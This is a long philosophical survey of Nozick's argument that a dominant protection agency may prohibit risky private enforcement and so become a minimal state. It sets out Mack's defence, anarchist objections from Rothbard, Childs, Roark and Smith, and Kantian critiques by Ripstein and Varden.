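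Nozick's position is stronger than it may look because he doesn't give the agency a right to the final say, which would make its mistakes binding on the people it judged. The agency can be wrong, and the people it wrongs have a legitimate complaint. Its officers have no special immunity either, so anyone whose rights they violate may in principle punish them. Any legal system also has some last judge who may be mistaken. Nozick pointed out that, on Locke's view, citizens are still in a state of nature with respect to their highest court because they have no further appeal on earth.

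But this position limits Nozick's claim to have shown how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. An agency that bans two sound methods by mistake has violated the rights of two people, so his claim holds only for an agency that makes no such mistakes on its way to power.

Nozick could avoid this by letting the agency act on its beliefs. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick needs to do this, since otherwise his account would get stuck on which procedures are actually risky. Yet if an honest belief is enough for the agency, it should be enough for Ana, who may honestly believe that the agency's courts are unreliable. Her right to punish its officers would then be as good as their right to punish her.

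The right to be shown helps Nozick somewhat. If Ana has not shown that her method is reliable, the agency may resist it without wronging her, even if the method is excellent. That covers mistakes the agency makes for lack of information, but not those it makes after Ana has given it everything it asked for. It also doesn't explain why the agency may punish her for resisting the agency's own procedures. Nozick says the agency will punish her because it judges its procedures reliable and "believes this to be generally known". But Ana has a right to have the information available, and the agency's belief that people know how good its courts are doesn't make it available.

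### Copies of the agency's own methods

Nozick predicted that the agency would strongly tend to judge other people's procedures unreliable or unfair, even when they were the "same" procedures it uses itself. He gave no reason, but some are easy to think of. A jury trial depends on who picks the jurors, and the agency would have good reason to worry if Ana's brother picked them. The agency also has a commercial motive. Nozick noted that only the agency can guarantee its customers that nobody will use a procedure on them unless it deems the procedure appropriate. That guarantee is a selling point, and approving a competitor's trials would help the competitor win customers.

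The prediction is awkward for Nozick because he also held that people must tolerate procedures close to their own. A faithful copy of the agency's procedure, run by equally careful people, is about as close as a procedure can get. So he expected the agency to be regularly tempted to ban procedures it has no right to ban.

Warren objects that if the agency judges a competitor's procedure to be safe, then even on Nozick's principles it can't shield its clients from that procedure, which casts doubt on its monopoly. Nozick can fairly answer that the agency has a monopoly on overseeing procedures and needn't carry out every punishment itself. Even if it approved most of the procedures it examined, it would still be the only agency that could stop others from using the ones it disapproved of.

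### Mack's right to monitor

The philosopher Eric Mack defended Nozick's argument in a 2024 essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary. He sorted the other agencies into three groups by how much risk they pose to the dominant agency's clients. The dominant agency must leave low-risk competitors alone and may simply suppress very dangerous ones, which Mack counts as outlaws. The agencies in between pose more risk than the clients should have to tolerate, but not enough to justify an outright ban, so the dominant agency may stop them only if it compensates them.

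Mack compares the middle group to a huge dead tree on a neighbour's land. If there is a 10 percent chance that it will fall on your house in a storm, you may perhaps insist that the neighbour remove it, provided you pay some or all of the bill. The comparison makes the compromise look reasonable, but Nozick also treated widespread fear as a reason to prohibit an act outright, even when the person responsible offers compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he seems simply to assume that the dominant agency's own measures will not frighten people in a way that complicates the argument. People may well fear an agency that can close down every other enforcer more than they fear a neighbour with a dead tree.

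Sorting competitors by risk also leaves some of them free. One might pledge to copy everything the dominant agency does, and would then pose no more risk than that agency. Mack deals with this competitor by giving the dominant agency a right to monitor it. The dominant agency may demand satisfactory evidence that the competitor's procedures are at most slightly riskier than its own, inspect them regularly, and insist that the competitor give up any that the dominant agency considers too risky. If the competitor refuses, the dominant agency may treat its procedures as unreliable, however good they are. Again, the dominant agency must pay compensation. Mack thinks Nozick believed, without quite saying so, that this turns the competitor into a dependent affiliate. The dominant agency therefore closes or supervises every other non-outlaw agency, including the safest.

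Ben's right to be shown covers information about a procedure that someone is about to apply to him. It doesn't follow that his agency may inspect Ana's methods every month and order her to change them. Mack himself identifies part of the problem in a note. Nozick uses "unreliable" both for agencies that are too risky and for those that are safe enough but won't submit to monitoring, which hides the need for a separate argument against the second group. If Ana has an excellent method, refusing to let inspectors see it gives them some reason to be suspicious but doesn't make it riskier.

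### The banknote on the sidewalk

Mack acknowledges that if the dominant agency has a right to monitor others, those others have the same right to monitor it. He answers that they lack the power to do so, and that nothing about this is illicit. Suppose two people notice an abandoned $20 bill on the sidewalk. Both are free to pick it up, the quicker one gets it, and the slower one has no grounds for complaint. Similarly, he argues, the dominant agency wrongs nobody by being the one that exercised a right they all had.

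The comparison works for the way an agency becomes dominant. If it attracts more customers than its competitors, they lose nothing they were entitled to. Nozick made a similar point about restaurants. No restaurant is entitled to your business, but once you choose one, it is entitled to serve you and bill you. Likewise, no agency is entitled to be dominant, but it is entitled to use the powers its clients have given it. Ana, however, unlike the restaurant's customer, never chose the agency.

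The comparison doesn't work for what the agency does to Ana next. Whoever gets the $20 bill gains no say over what the person who missed it may do, but the agency's success makes it a judge over Ana, with the power to ban her methods and punish her for using them.

Also, only one of the two people can have the bill, whereas two parties can inspect each other. Suppose two climbers are about to share a rope, and each has a right to check the other's knots. The stronger one checks his partner's knots and then refuses to let her check his. Checking first left her right intact, and his refusal prevents her from using it. If the agency may inspect Ana's methods, its greater strength is no reason to stop her from inspecting the agency's, and it could open its records to her without giving up any of its own rights.

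When the two of them disagree, they can't both have the last word. The last word is scarce, like the bill, and this is the best case for Mack's comparison. But whoever takes the last word gains power over the other person, and Ana already had her own claims against wrongful interference. Mack seems uneasy about this too. He asks in a note whether the stronger agency might be more like someone who impermissibly pushes the other person aside to get to the bill.

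Nozick had another reason to think the agency has more standing than Ana. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 people in the territory are clients. If the right to punish belonged to everybody jointly, the agency would leave out only ten people when it punished a robber, whereas Ana would leave out 999. Nozick offered this argument only to the extent that the right is a joint one, and he noted that it would be the only joint right in the state of nature. The argument concerns who should carry out a punishment, and it doesn't show that the agency's procedures convict fewer innocent people than Ana's do.

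### What restrains the agency

Mack's main worry about his own defence is what would keep such an agency in check. It is a business with customers, managers, shareholders and a chief executive, but no legislature, constitution or separation of powers. He asks whether any independent body of law would bind the agency, where that law would come from, and how well the law would stand up to the agency's judgments and demands.

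Competition restrains most businesses, and Nozick said that other agencies could enter the market and try to win customers away. Mack distinguishes two advantages that the dominant agency has over them. While it is growing, it attracts people because most of their neighbours already use it, so it can settle their disputes under familiar rules. Once it is dominant, it also decides whether a would-be competitor's services are reliable enough to be sold. Mack considers this second advantage a political power that the agency will probably use for profit, and he suspects that Nozick gave his minimal state more power than he realised.

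It is hard to see how Nozick could rely on competition anyway. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, an agency with enough competition to keep its prices down and its quality up would have too much to count as a state. The same entry suggests that an agency might commit itself to constitution-like rules to reassure potential clients. That could help while the agency still needs to attract people. Once it is dominant, dissatisfied clients have few alternatives, and Ana, who never signed anything, can't hold it to a promise it made to them.

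Nozick mostly relied on his assumption that people generally do what morality requires. He admitted that an agency might not pay the independents it has disarmed the compensation it owes them, and that his account would be more convincing if it also identified incentives for paying. The assumption suited his aim of showing that a state could arise legitimately, but it gives Ana little protection from an agency that sincerely believes it is doing right and is wrong about her method.

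### Rivals that are only growing stronger

Nozick did set one firm limit on what the agency may forbid. It may not stop competitors from growing just because a stronger competitor could endanger its clients. If the right of self-defence that allows it to stop risky procedures extended that far, the agency could forbid people to join other agencies, forbid small agencies to combine, and forbid its own clients to leave. By the same reasoning, Ana could forbid her neighbours to form an agency, because she will be less safe once they have one. Everyone would then have a right to prevent the state that self-defence was supposed to justify.

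Nozick used a small game to show how strong the temptation is. Two people each decide whether to join a protection agency and whether to try to stop the other from joining one. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the person choosing the row, and the second is its value to the other person. Nozick left the value of having no agencies unspecified, so it appears as *x*.

| | Other joins and allows | Other joins and forbids | Other stays out |
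|---|---|---|---|
| **Join and allow** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | 10, 0 |
| **Join and forbid** | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | *x*, *x* |

Whatever the other person does, joining and forbidding is at least as good as joining and allowing, and sometimes better. It is also better than staying out as long as *x* is below 10. So if both act only from self-interest, each will join and try to stop the other from joining, and both will get 5. If *x* is 7, both would have been better off with no agencies. Self-interest won't stop people from forbidding others to join, so Nozick needed a moral reason why they may not.

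He found one by thinking about war. On the usual view, a country may strike first at a neighbour that is about to attack, but not at one that is merely getting stronger and might attack some day. Suppose neutral experts think there is a 5 percent chance that a neighbour building up its army will attack within ten years. Suppose instead that the neighbour has begun the countdown on a new weapon, which has a 5 percent chance of conquering the country and will otherwise do nothing. Nozick thought the country could act against the weapon but not the army. The probability is the same in both cases, so it can't by itself explain why one strike is allowed and the other isn't.

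The difference is that the army will do no harm unless the neighbour then decides to attack, whereas the weapon can go off without any further decision. Nozick concluded that people may not prohibit an act that isn't wrong in itself merely because it makes the person more likely to decide to do wrong later, though they may prohibit it if it is a planned step towards the wrong. An unreliable enforcer can punish an innocent man while following her procedure in good faith, without any further decision to do wrong. An agency that signs up new clients would first have to decide to mistreat somebody. The dominant agency may therefore stop the enforcer but not the recruitment.

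An obvious objection is that by the time the growing agency decides to do wrong, the dominant agency may be too weak to stop it. Nozick accepted that this could happen, but he thought it was not absurd to make people wait anyway if the growing agency has good reasons for what it is doing and has not committed itself to any wrong.

Warren accuses Nozick of blurring the line between an act that begins to violate someone's rights, such as an armed robber trying to enter a house, and one that only makes a violation more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza. But Nozick's limit protects the robbers' meeting, at least until they start to plan a robbery. Their real disagreement is about enforcement by untested methods, which Nozick treats like the armed robber trying to enter the house. His reason for doing so is much stronger when the method is known to be bad than when nothing is known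 about it.

The dominant agency can easily get around this limit, because the limit rules out only one reason for a ban and the agency can often find another. Suppose Ana and two hundred neighbours start an agency. The dominant agency may not close it down for being large, but may forbid it to use any procedure on the dominant agency's clients that the dominant agency's examiners consider unreliable. Nozick expected those examiners to think badly even of copies of their own procedures. Since nearly everyone in the territory is a client of the dominant agency, the new agency could then do very little for its own clients.

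## The anarchist position: strength gives no authority to set the standard

Roark (2007), in *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*, imagines a territory of twelve people. One of them, Tina, announces that she alone will decide who may use force and will punish anyone who uses it without her approval. Ten neighbours sign her notice and one refuses. Roark asks what entitles her to enforce it against the one who refused. He then supposes that she has Superman's strength. She can now enforce the notice against anybody, but Roark sees no reason to think that she has become any more just.

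Nozick agreed that strength adds nothing to an agency's moral standing, so Tina's case does not refute him. But it does mean his agency needs another ground for stopping Ana, and he found one in the risk her method poses to Ben. The individualist anarchists argue that this ground also fails, which would leave the agency with only its strength.

### Force against people who are merely risky

Murray Rothbard replied to Nozick in 1977, and Mises Daily carries a later version as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. He held that nobody may use force against a person who is not "directly engaged in an overt act of aggression". If fear of what Ana's method might do can justify stopping her, he argued, then fear can justify almost anything. Drunk people commit more crimes and drive more carelessly than sober ones, so a government that may forbid risky conduct and compensate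 people could ban alcohol and hand out free grape juice. Rothbard thought nothing in this principle would prevent a state founded on it from becoming totalitarian.

Nozick could answer with the limit he set on stopping rivals from growing. Most drinkers will harm somebody only if they later decide to, so having a drink is more like building up an army than starting the countdown on a weapon. This answer doesn't cover drunk drivers, who can kill without deciding to. But they are a problem for Rothbard too, because his rule seems to make everyone wait until the car hits somebody. Warren, who mostly sides with Rothbard and would allow force once a person begins an aggressive action, admits that this test doesn't obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments.

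Roark makes the objection more precise with another example. Half the people in a territory have light skin and half have dark skin. The light-skinned people misuse force 70 percent of the time when they enforce their rights, and the dark-skinned people, who run the agency, do so 2 percent of the time. Roark thinks the agency still may not forbid all light-skinned people to enforce their rights, because it must know something about the particular person it stops. Nozick can reply that his agency judges Ana's procedure, not her group. That reply is good if the agency has examined her procedure and found it bad, but poor if the agency's only complaint is that it knows nothing about the procedure.

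But Ana is using force, not just creating a risk, when she comes to Ben's door to seize him. If Ben is innocent, she is committing aggression even by Rothbard's standard, and his agency may stop her. If he is guilty, the anarchists think she is collecting what he owes her, and the agency must stand aside. So Rothbard's rule can guide the agency's guards only if they know whether Ben is guilty.

Roark accepts the consequence. He argues that nobody has a right to restrain both sides in a fight while working out who is in the right, so no client can give an agency that right. He points out that Nozick required soldiers to find out for themselves whether their side's cause was just, and asks why an agency may fight for clients on their word alone. He says an agency that protects a guilty client in good faith may be blameless but still violates the victim's rights.

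Nozick can fairly answer that the soldier kills people, while the agency only makes Ana wait. Roark concedes in a note that his view severely restricts the defence of people who might be innocent.

### The agency as the greater danger

Sanders, in *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, describes the dispute from the other side. Joe Bock reads tea leaves to find out who stole his rocking chair. The Robert Nozick Agency uses lengthy investigations and trials, which Joe considers a superstition. He has checked several of its verdicts against the tea leaves and found most of them wrong. He would leave the agency alone if it weren't for the risk that it might convict him.

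The agency's staff may be doing the same ridiculous thing as Joe when they judge other people's methods by their own. Rothbard concluded that if the agency may bar independents from risky activities, independents may bar the agency from them too, and he thought the independents had the better reason. He quoted his fellow anarchist Roy Childs, who asked what would hold a monopoly in check. Careful trials cost money, so an agency without competitors will be tempted to economise on them, and it alone will judge whether they are still good enough. If one agency among many starts abusing people, the others can fight it. Rothbard thought the crimes of actual states showed that an unchecked monopoly is far more dangerous than a few unreliable private courts.

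Whether the agency is the riskier enforcer depends partly on what one counts. Suppose a tea-leaf reader convicts ten people in ten years, five of them innocent, while the agency convicts 10,000 people, 200 of them innocent. The agency has harmed forty times as many innocent people, but anyone about to face judgment would be much safer with the agency. Nozick's principle protects the particular person about to be punished, so by his measure the tea-leaf reader is the riskier enforcer.

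Nozick can also say that an agency with good procedures today would have to decide to abuse its position, and that people may not stop it merely because it might. Rothbard can hardly object, since he too forbids force against people who have not yet attacked anyone. But courts can get worse without anyone deciding to do wrong. Overworked staff may shorten hearings and stop checking alibis, yet believe that their verdicts are as reliable as before. Ana would then be entitled to resist them on Nozick's own principles, but she would lose because the agency is stronger.

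### A rival with open books

Childs made a narrower objection in "The Invisible Hand Strikes Back" (1977), which Rothbard quotes at length. Suppose a new agency copies the dominant agency's procedures exactly and invites that agency's staff to sit in on every trial. Nobody can say that the new agency is riskier than the dominant one. If the new agency is too risky to permit, so is the dominant one, and people may prohibit both. If the new agency is safe enough, the dominant one has to tolerate it as a competitor.

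Childs expected the competitor to win, because the dominant agency has to compensate people whose methods it has banned and pay staff to watch the competitor. Suppose each agency spends $100 a year per client on guards and trials, and the dominant one spends another $20 on compensation and inspection. The competitor can charge $110 and make a profit, while the dominant agency loses money at any price below $120. Clients leave, other firms copy the competitor, and the dominant agency eventually finds it cheaper to make agreements with these firms than to keep watching them. It has then become one agency among many without anyone violating anyone's rights.

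Sanders had already raised Warren's objection that the agency can't shield its clients from a procedure it knows to be safe, and he concluded that the agency lacks even a de facto monopoly.

Childs's newcomer lets the dominant agency watch, which answers the worry that other people may run the same procedure badly. But a firm that the dominant agency supervises looks much like the supervised affiliate in Mack's defence of Nozick, and Nozick could say that the two firms together form one state. Childs's argument therefore needs the later stage, when the supervision ends, and that stage depends on a forecast about costs. The forecast could easily be wrong, because clients may pay $10 more to belong to the agency that wins fights.

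Childs is correct about rights, though. An agency that shows its procedures are as safe as the dominant agency's has done everything Nozick could ask of it. The dominant agency then has no right to ban it, and could do so only because it is stronger.

### Paying afterwards

The anarchists also offer a different way to deal with bad enforcers, starting from Barnett's (1977) claim in *Whither anarchy?* that a victim's right to take restitution from a suspect depends on the suspect's actual guilt, not on what anyone knows about it. On this view, Ana needs nobody's permission to act, and using an untested method is not a separate offence. If she picks the wrong man, Roark says, he may defend himself, and he or his helpers may hold her liable afterwards, as they could after any other violation of his rights.

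Ana still may not wrong people just because she will compensate them. Barnett insisted that compensation, unlike a price the other person has agreed to, never makes an aggression permissible. An innocent man may fight her off even if she has the money ready.

Roark supports this position with Nozick's own view that an attacker can't claim self-defence when his victim fights back, because the attacker has put himself at a "moral disadvantage". Suppose Jim breaks Joe's arm, and Joe comes to collect restitution a week later. Roark asks why a week's delay should entitle Jim to resist, or to demand that Joe first explain how he identified him. Nozick could reply that Joe knew who was attacking him during the fight but may be mistaken a week later. But that reply concerns what Joe knows, and it gives a guilty Jim no complaint of his own.

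Sanders doubts that ignorance is enough to make Joe punishable. He suggests that the man in Nozick's example of the two thieves does wrong because he is only trying to take what isn't his, whereas an enforcer like Ana believes the other person is guilty and is trying to do justice. The distinction helps Ana, who has questioned witnesses and weighed their answers, but it shouldn't excuse the tea-leaf reader. People may blame a man who drives with his eyes shut for not looking, even though he too means no harm.

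Nozick's main argument against letting people do frightening things as long as they compensate their victims was that everyone who was afraid but never became a victim would go uncompensated. Roark replies that nobody has a right not to be afraid of what others may rightfully do. In his example, a psychic with an excellent record announces that Tom is a demon who will destroy the world. People have good reason to be afraid, but Tom is harmless and owes them nothing. The example shows that Tom needn't compensate people for their mistakes about him. It doesn't answer Nozick's worry, because people who live near a careless enforcer fear that she will punish them for something they didn't do, which would violate their rights.

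Payment works well when the mistake was about money. If Ana takes $900 from the wrong man, she can return it and add something for his trouble. If she locks him up for a year, she can't give him the year back, and she may not be able to afford what a fair court would award him. The anarchists reduce this problem by favouring restitution over punishment. This brings them closer to Nozick than they seem, since he too would let Ana quietly take back the value of what she lost. They disagree with him mainly about violent punishment, where his case for stopping her beforehand is much stronger. Roark makes his position harder to defend by allowing restitution to include torture if a victim of a terrible crime could not be made whole in any other way, because torturing the wrong person can't be undone.

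### Rights to a procedure

Rothbard had another reason for denying that anyone has procedural rights. He thought that a genuine right requires only that other people leave you alone, so Crusoe could have it on his island. A right to a low-risk trial requires skilled people to provide one, so he considered it no more genuine than a right to a living wage. Nozick can easily answer that Ben demands only that people without a reliable way of judging him leave him alone, which Crusoe could demand too.

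The philosopher Jeffrey Paul, in "Nozick, Anarchism and Procedural Rights" (1977), raised a harder problem, which Rothbard summarises in a note. If Ben has a right to have his guilt settled by a proper procedure, he seems also to have a right to a proper procedure for deciding which procedures are proper. People would then need a third procedure to choose the second, and so on without end.

The right to be shown avoids this regress because Ben judges the information for himself. But Nozick recognised that the regress returns if Ben and Ana disagree about her method and look for a further procedure to settle the disagreement.

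### Absolute and restricted rights

Warren traces much of the disagreement to two ideas of what a right is. If rights are absolute, only a person's informed consent permits others to cross the boundaries that protect her. Warren considers exceptions for cases where consent is impossible, where catastrophe is imminent, or where one crossing prevents another. Restricted rights allow further exceptions. Nozick needs these because he lets the agency use force against Ana without her consent as long as it compensates her.

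Warren thinks Nozick has a problem whether rights are absolute or restricted. Absolute rights forbid the agency to stop Ana. Restricted rights may allow it, but Warren sees no principled way to keep the exceptions few, and he expects them to justify a much larger state than Nozick wanted. He also asks whether Nozick meant that a minimal state *could* arise without violating rights or that it *would* have, and concludes that the argument fails on both readings. He thinks even the weaker claim, that it could, fails when the agency starts to prohibit risky procedures.

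Nozick would answer that the agency does not violate Ana's rights if it compensates her. Warren grants that many critics overlook this. He also quotes Robert Paul Wolff, a left-wing anarchist, who thought that banning every boundary crossing without consent would leave people unable to do anything.

The exception for preventing another crossing may support Nozick further. Warren's example is a man who cuts across a neighbour's land to escape an axe murderer. Delaying Ana for three weeks to keep her from imprisoning an innocent man also looks like a small crossing that prevents a large one. Warren is sceptical of this exception, and the cases differ because the murderer is certainly there, whereas Ben may be guilty. Still, an anarchist who accepts the exception will find it hard to object to every delay, though the exception supports a lasting ban much less.

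### Smith's third parties

George H. Smith wanted to explain why enforcers need good procedures without giving anyone a right to those procedures. He made the argument about Crusoe, Friday and the bystander, mentioned earlier, and based a theory of private courts on it in *Justice Entrepreneurship In a Free Market* (1979).

In Smith's main example, a man believes another man stole his wallet, with $100 in it, at a party. The next day he meets the suspect in the street and wrestles him to the ground to get it back. A passerby who knows neither of them comes to the suspect's aid and breaks the first man's arm. Smith holds that the passerby owes nothing for the broken arm, even if the suspect did steal the wallet. People who see someone start using force may presume that he is the aggressor until they have evidence that he isn't. Smith calls this the presumption of invasion. Without it, passersby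 would have to establish who owned the wallet before they could help, and most attacks would be over by then.

Anyone who enforces a verdict by force therefore has a practical reason to justify it to third parties first. Smith expected agencies to sell this service. An agency takes over the victim's risk, holds a trial that convinces the public, and then collects the restitution. If its trials look unfair, outsiders will treat it as a gang and its clients will go elsewhere.

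Smith derived fairly detailed rules from this, and they bind the dominant agency as much as they bind Ana. An agency must publish its procedures, keep careful records, and admit interested outsiders unless the defendant wants them excluded. It must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and may not use force on the defendant before then. It must provide him with a lawyer, free of charge if he is acquitted. Smith also suggests that it notify other agencies of a guilty verdict and give them a chance to challenge it. If it later learns that it convicted an innocent person, it owes him compensation. An agency that reads tea leaves would have the burden of proving that the method works.

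This is the anarchists' best alternative to Nozick, because it gives enforcers a reason to care about reliability and lets no agency exempt itself. But a trial can convince the public without being accurate. Smith admitted that a society's courts usually reflect its intellectual standards, and that trial by combat was "quite logical" for jurists who believed God would protect the innocent. An agency that used trial by combat in such a society could have satisfied every third party and still convicted many innocent people.

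The theory also helps the dominant agency in a way that Smith can't have wanted. Barnett objected that someone who defends Ben exercises Ben's own right of self-defence, which Ben doesn't have if he is guilty. Smith replied in *Justice Entrepreneurship Revisited* that everyone has a right of their own to stop aggression. For instance, a bystander may pull a thug off a pacifist even if the pacifist wants no violent help. But then the agency doesn't need to rely on Ben's right. It may use its own right to stop Ana until she has publicly shown that she has a case. This largely solves Nozick's problem with guilty clients, though only when the agency is delaying enforcement, not when it is punishing someone.

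### Who counts as a competent third party

Strasnick, in *"Justice Entrepreneurship in A Free Market": Comment*, turned the wallet example against Smith. He supposed that one man was an independent and the other a client of the dominant agency. The agency's guards arrive as third parties, presume that the independent is the aggressor, and ask him for proof. They accept only proof by the agency's own procedures, so he can never satisfy them. Everybody has the right to intervene based on what they know, but only the agency has the power, so Smith's rule leads to the same monopoly as Nozick's.

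Smith had tried to prevent this by arguing that some procedures are objectively sound, whoever uses them. Strasnick doubted that anyone could show which ones. He noted that Smith gave no evidence that public trials find the truth more often than tea leaves do, and he joked about sending people questionnaires after their trials asking whether the verdict was correct. Smith answered that a verdict is a claim to knowledge like any other, so anyone who can explain why tea leaves are bad evidence elsewhere can explain why they are bad evidence in court. On this view, someone who rejects all such explanations faces a general problem about knowledge, not one specific to courts.

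That answer works well for tea leaves but helps less with Ana's interviews, about which careful people might disagree. Even if one side is objectively right, Ana and the agency still have to act while they disagree.

In a note to his reply, Smith explained that he had in mind an ideal third party, who is impartial, reasonable and prudent. On his view, a third party who intervenes recklessly is liable for the harm, and a court decides afterwards whether he was reckless. This gives Smith a better answer to Strasnick than the one about knowledge, because an agency that accepts only its own proof and is paid to protect one of the two men is hardly impartial.

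But somebody has to rule that the agency was not impartial. Suppose Ana holds a public trial, and ten neighbours with no stake in the matter find her case against Ben convincing. The agency's examiners do not, and its guards rescue him. If she sues the agency in its own court, it judges itself. If she sues in another court and wins, the agency can ignore the ruling unless the people willing to enforce it are together stronger than the agency. Strength therefore matters again, because it lets the agency decide which third parties to listen to.

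It would matter less in the society Smith had in mind, where many agencies of similar strength could join forces against one that defied a respected court. Rothbard asked why the dominant agency and the independents couldn't agree on an arbitrator in advance. They could, but an agency that expects to win without an arbitrator has little reason to accept one. The ten neighbours can still say that Ana proved her case and that the agency wronged her, and the agency's strength is no evidence that they are mistaken.

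## The Kantian position: no private judge may decide, however accurate

Nozick and the anarchists disagree about whether the agency may stop Ana, but they agree that she began with a right to judge and punish Ben. Immanuel Kant rejected that premise. In his view, neither Ana nor the agency may impose a verdict on anyone, no matter which is the better judge, because both are private parties.

### What seems right to each person

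In his main political work, the *Doctrine of Right* (1797; titled *Science of Right* in one English translation), Kant argues that without public law, however well-disposed people may be, each person does what seems good and right to him, whatever the others think. If two of them disagree about a right, no judge has the authority to settle the matter for both. This argument doesn't depend on the bias and anger that Locke expected of people judging their own cases.

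Kant thought that people who intend to stay in a state of nature do each other no wrong even when they fight, because whatever one of them may do, the others may do too. But they are all in the wrong "in the highest degree" for being willing to live where nobody's rights are secure. He concluded that anyone who can't avoid dealing with others must join them under public law, and that they may force him to if he refuses. Locke ruled out such force, and Nozick tried to derive a state without it.

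Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom*, divides Kant's argument into three problems. The first concerns property. If Ana fences an unowned field, everybody else acquires a duty to keep off it, although they had no part in her decision. The second concerns enforcement. Ben has no duty to leave Ana's belongings alone unless he has some assurance that she will leave his alone, and in the state of nature nobody can give him that assurance. The third concerns applying rules to cases. Ana and Ben may own neighbouring fields and honestly disagree about where the boundary runs. Neither has a duty to give way, and if Ana does so to avoid a fight, Ben's opinion determines where her field ends.

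Kant's remedy is a legislature to authorise the rules, an executive to enforce them and a court to apply them. These institutions need powers that no private person has, so Nozick's agency could never acquire those powers from its clients.

### Why a better judge would not help

Ripstein argues that letting the better surveyor decide would not solve Ana and Ben's problem, because there is no fully settled boundary for the surveyor to find. Somebody has to judge how general rules apply to a particular case, since a further rule about how to apply them would need yet another rule. If Ana's judgment settles the matter, Ben's rights reach only as far as she thinks they do, however good a surveyor she is. A court's ruling may be mistaken, but it is final because the court has public authority to decide for everyone.

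One of Kant's examples shows how a court can rightly reach a different verdict from a private reasoner. Suppose you buy a horse at a public market, following all the rules of sale, and later learn that the seller didn't own it. A private reasoner would conclude that the horse still belongs to its real owner, since the seller couldn't pass on a right he didn't have. But buyers often can't trace ownership to its origin, so a court may rule that a proper sale makes the horse yours and leave the real owner to claim against the seller. Kant thought each verdict was correct from its own point of view. A private judge who knew the horse's whole history would still have no more authority than you or the real owner to choose the market rule for everybody.

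The argument is less convincing about plain facts. Ben either broke into Ana's house or he didn't, and a more accurate investigator is more likely to find out. A Kantian can answer that reaching a verdict also requires someone to decide how much evidence is enough and how severe the punishment should be. Ripstein makes a similar point about fights. Suppose Ana comes to seize Ben and the agency's guards resist her, each side honestly believing that it is only defending someone's rights. Who struck first is a question of fact, but the answer doesn't settle who was entitled to use force. Only a public court can make a ruling, binding on both sides, that one of them was mistaken.

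Under the Kantian position, a guilty Ben has the complaint that Nozick had trouble finding for him. If Ana comes to take her property back, she is using private force, and he may resist it. But the position also greatly weakens Ana's claim against Ben, because rights to belongings are only provisional in the state of nature. If he emptied her house while she was out, he violated no right that anyone could enforce. Her right over her own body doesn't depend on a state, so she could have fought him off if he had attacked her. Kant did think that property counted for something without a state, since people would otherwise have no reason to create one. Even so, many readers will find it easier to believe that Ben wronged Ana by robbing her than that she would wrong him by taking her things back.

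### Varden's dilemma about compensation

In *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist* (2009), the philosopher Helga Varden uses Kant's ideas to criticize Nozick on his own terms. Nozick's agency becomes a minimal state, rather than just a large firm, when it compensates the independents whose enforcement it prohibits. Varden asks which independents the prohibition covers. Suppose that Ana uses a reliable method and her neighbour Carl reads tea leaves.

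Varden argues that if the agency bans only Carl's method, compensation is unnecessary, because nobody has a right to be paid for giving up an unreliable procedure. Nozick then has no argument for how the agency becomes a state.

If the agency also bans Ana's method and compensates her, it violates Nozick's principles. It restricts Ana because of what Carl does, although Nozick wanted to justify the state through rightful dealings between two parties at a time. His argument about risk doesn't apply to her, since her method isn't too risky. Her compensation is access to the agency's courts, which the agency wanted her to use anyway. When she accuses a client, the client's own paid agent chooses the procedure and decides whether she has proved her case. Varden adds that a punishment the client has agreed to in advance, from an agent acting on the client's behalf, is hardly coercive punishment.

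The objection to banning everyone is very strong, but the other half of the dilemma is weaker. Nozick thought that people can be owed compensation for being banned from doing something they had no right to do. He would compensate an epileptic who is banned from driving, and Carl also loses something important, because he can no longer deter robbers. Varden treats it as obvious that Carl is owed nothing, but Nozick could reasonably deny this.

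### The victim who saw his attacker

Varden also argues that people in the state of nature could not rightfully set up a protection agency. In her example, a neighbour ties a man down in his own kitchen in broad daylight and rapes him. The victim sees the attacker clearly, but the attacker leaves no physical evidence. If people have a natural right to punish, the victim may act on what he knows. He should make sure he wasn't dreaming, but he doesn't have to prove anything to another neighbour. If the kitchen had been dark and he had recognised only the attacker's voice and build, he would need more evidence, but he still wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

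The next day the victim captures the attacker and locks him up while he works out a suitable punishment. The attacker shouts that he has authorised another neighbour to exercise his procedural rights. If people can hand over such rights, the victim must now prove his case to that neighbour, or to an agency if the attacker has hired one. An agency that wasn't there will have only one man's word against another's, and will ask for more evidence. The victim knows what he knew the day before, but by handing over his rights the attacker has picked the judge and raised the standard of proof.

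If people cannot hand over these rights, there can be no agencies. If they can, a victim may enforce his rights only with the consent of someone his attacker has chosen. Varden concludes that the problem is the natural right to punish itself.

George H. Smith's theory gives the anarchist a partial reply, because outsiders who intervene in their own right don't need the attacker's authorisation. But the victim would still have to satisfy these outsiders to avoid a fight with them.

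A state might not give the man in the kitchen what he wants either, since its judge wasn't there and may acquit the attacker for lack of evidence. Varden would answer that the court represents both men and neither in particular, so it has the standing to decide how much proof is required. That gives the victim a reason to accept the acquittal that he wouldn't have if the attacker's friend were the judge. But a guilty man still goes unpunished, and an anarchist can fairly ask why a victim who knows the truth should care more about the judge's standing than about the verdict.

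### Several reasonable procedures

Nozick asked reasonable people who favour different procedures to tolerate those close to their own. Varden concludes, more radically, that no private judge may decide which procedure to use, however accurate that judge is. Suppose Ana would convict on the word of two independent witnesses, while Ben thinks that nobody should be convicted without physical evidence. Both standards are reasonable, and natural law doesn't determine which to use. If Ana applies her standard to Ben, his punishment depends on her preference. Likewise, if the agency applies its own standard to Ana, her punishment depends on the preference of the agency's staff.

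Locke described freedom as living under the law of nature without depending on another person's will. Varden argues that private enforcement can never respect this freedom, because the enforcer has to pick one of several reasonable procedures and impose it on someone else. Only a public authority, which acts for everyone rather than for any one person, may make this choice. Different states may choose different procedures, but each state's choice still binds the people who live there.

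Ana therefore may not remain an independent, and nobody wrongs her by making her join. Nozick could use Varden's argument to justify a state with a complete monopoly on enforcement, but he would have to give up the natural right to punish from which he had tried to derive that state.

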